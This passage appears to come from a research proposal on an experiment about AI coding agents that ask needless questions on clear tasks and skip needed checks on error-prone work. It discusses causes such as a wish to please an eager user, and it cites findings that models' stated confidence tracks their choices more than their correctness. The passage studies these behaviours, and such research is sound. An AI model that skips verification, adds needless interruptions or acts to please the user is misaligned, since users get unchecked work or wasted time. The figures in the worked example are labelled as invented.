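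The two faults could also have different kinds of cause. An agent might skip checks because it overestimates its work, and ask needless questions because its training rewarded pausing. Giving it both probabilities would then reduce only the missing checks, and training it on when to ask would reduce only the questions. Or the agent might misjudge both the request and its work, but for separate reasons. Giving it both probabilities would then reduce both faults, while giving it either one alone would correct only one fault.

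### An invented result

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that at baseline, the agent asks a needless question on 40 of the 100 clear, error-prone tasks and skips a needed check on 50. When it receives both probabilities, needless questions fall to 20. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.063

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so it runs from about 8 to 32 points. This calculation treats the two sets of runs as independent. Both sets use the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would usually give a narrower interval.

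Suppose missing checks also fall, from 50 to 30. That drop, with an interval of about 7 to 33 points, fits the shared-uncertainty explanation, but researchers should look at the other tasks before accepting it. If the agent still asks about 70 of the 100 ambiguous requests with error-prone work, as it did before, it has become better at choosing when to ask. If that number has dropped to 50, it may be asking less about everything. Similarly, a rise in needless checks on easy work would suggest that it is checking more of everything.

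If missing checks stay at 50, the probabilities have reduced over-asking but not under-checking. The agent didn't run a two-minute test on half the tasks, even though it had information that its work had a 40% chance of being wrong. Poor estimates can't easily explain those missing checks, so something else probably caused them.

However, 100 tasks are too few to be sure that missing checks didn't change. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14. Needless questions fell by 20 points more than missing checks did, but the interval for that gap is about 1 to 39 points. Narrowing the interval for missing checks to 5 points either way would take about 770 tasks in each arm.

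The remaining arms could then help find the cause. If adding the costs reduces missing checks from 50 to 25, that would suggest the agent had been giving checks too little weight. If missing checks return to 45 with the eager user and needless questions rise from 20 to 35, a wish to please is probably involved. If neither number changes, a separately trained habit is more likely.

With this many arms, some differences will look significant by chance, so researchers should choose the main comparisons before they start. The two most useful comparisons are between the arm with both probabilities and the baseline, and between the arm with an eager user and the arm with the same information but no eager user.

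### Stated confidence may not drive action

An agent may not act on the confidence it states, or its stated confidence may reflect a decision it is already inclined to make. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions, state their confidence, and then choose whether to show each answer to a user or withhold it. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence usually predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by up to 0.26 in AUROC. The probabilities the models gave to the answer options did not consistently predict the choice better than correctness.

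Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with those probabilities. The rest still predicted the choice but was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. So if an agent in the proposed experiment states higher confidence and asks fewer questions, it may have become more willing to go ahead even though its estimate of success hasn't changed.

A second measure of confidence would help. Researchers could repeat a task several times and see how often the results agree, or probe the activations of an open-weight model. They could also change the model's internal confidence directly. When Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, it declined 67% of questions with the lowest confidence and 7% with the highest.

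They attributed about two thirds of that effect to changes in confidence and a quarter to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. Changing activations is therefore an imperfect test of confidence. But if lowering an agent's confidence in its reading of a request also made it check its work more, that would be direct evidence of a link between doubt about the request and doubt about the work.

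### A probability can also be a hint

Giving an agent a probability can help it do the work as well as judge it. An agent told that its chance of success is only 60% may look for a trap and find the billing program. The loan hints described earlier had a similar problem, because they revealed the likely answer along with the likely accuracy. In Ding and colleagues' file-reading task, the probabilities showed which formats to try.

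The agent should therefore see the work probability only after it has finished its first version. The hidden tests can then confirm that first versions were equally good in every arm. The request probability is harder to separate from a hint, because telling an agent that it often misunderstands requests like this one also tells it that something may be missing. This arm can show whether an agent acts on doubt, but not whether it would have noticed the ambiguity on its own. The calibration copy gets no such hint during the test, so it can help answer the second question.

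### Instructions in the software

Coding tools often come with their own instructions, such as asking before making certain changes or running the tests before finishing. These instructions can cause or hide either fault. The main experiment should therefore use simple software with permission prompts switched off, and researchers should publish every instruction the agent receives. They could then repeat the most important conditions in an ordinary coding tool.

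Each arm of the proposed experiment should also use several wordings, spread evenly across the tasks, because wording can affect whether a model follows an instruction. Kumaran and colleagues told models to seek help when their confidence was below a stated threshold. This worked for GPT-4o, but Gemma 3 27B sought help less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 rewordings, and 13 of them made Gemma seek help more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. With only one wording, they might have concluded that Gemma couldn't follow such a rule.

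### Simulated users who invent answers

The simulated user should answer questions from a fixed sheet, written for each job before the experiment, and reply "I have no preference about that" to any question the sheet doesn't cover. This prevents the user from making up new requirements, which the simulated users in PersonaCUABench could do because they relied on their personal profiles for anything the instruction left open. A separate reviewer should check the replies against the sheet, and researchers should correct any errors and rerun the affected tasks in every arm.

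Even a consistent simulated user may not behave like a person. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with 451 people in which simulated users were wordier and more polite, and gave more complete information at the start. Researchers should repeat some of the tasks with real users. Those users could also rate how disruptive each question was, which would test whether 20 points is a reasonable penalty for an interruption.
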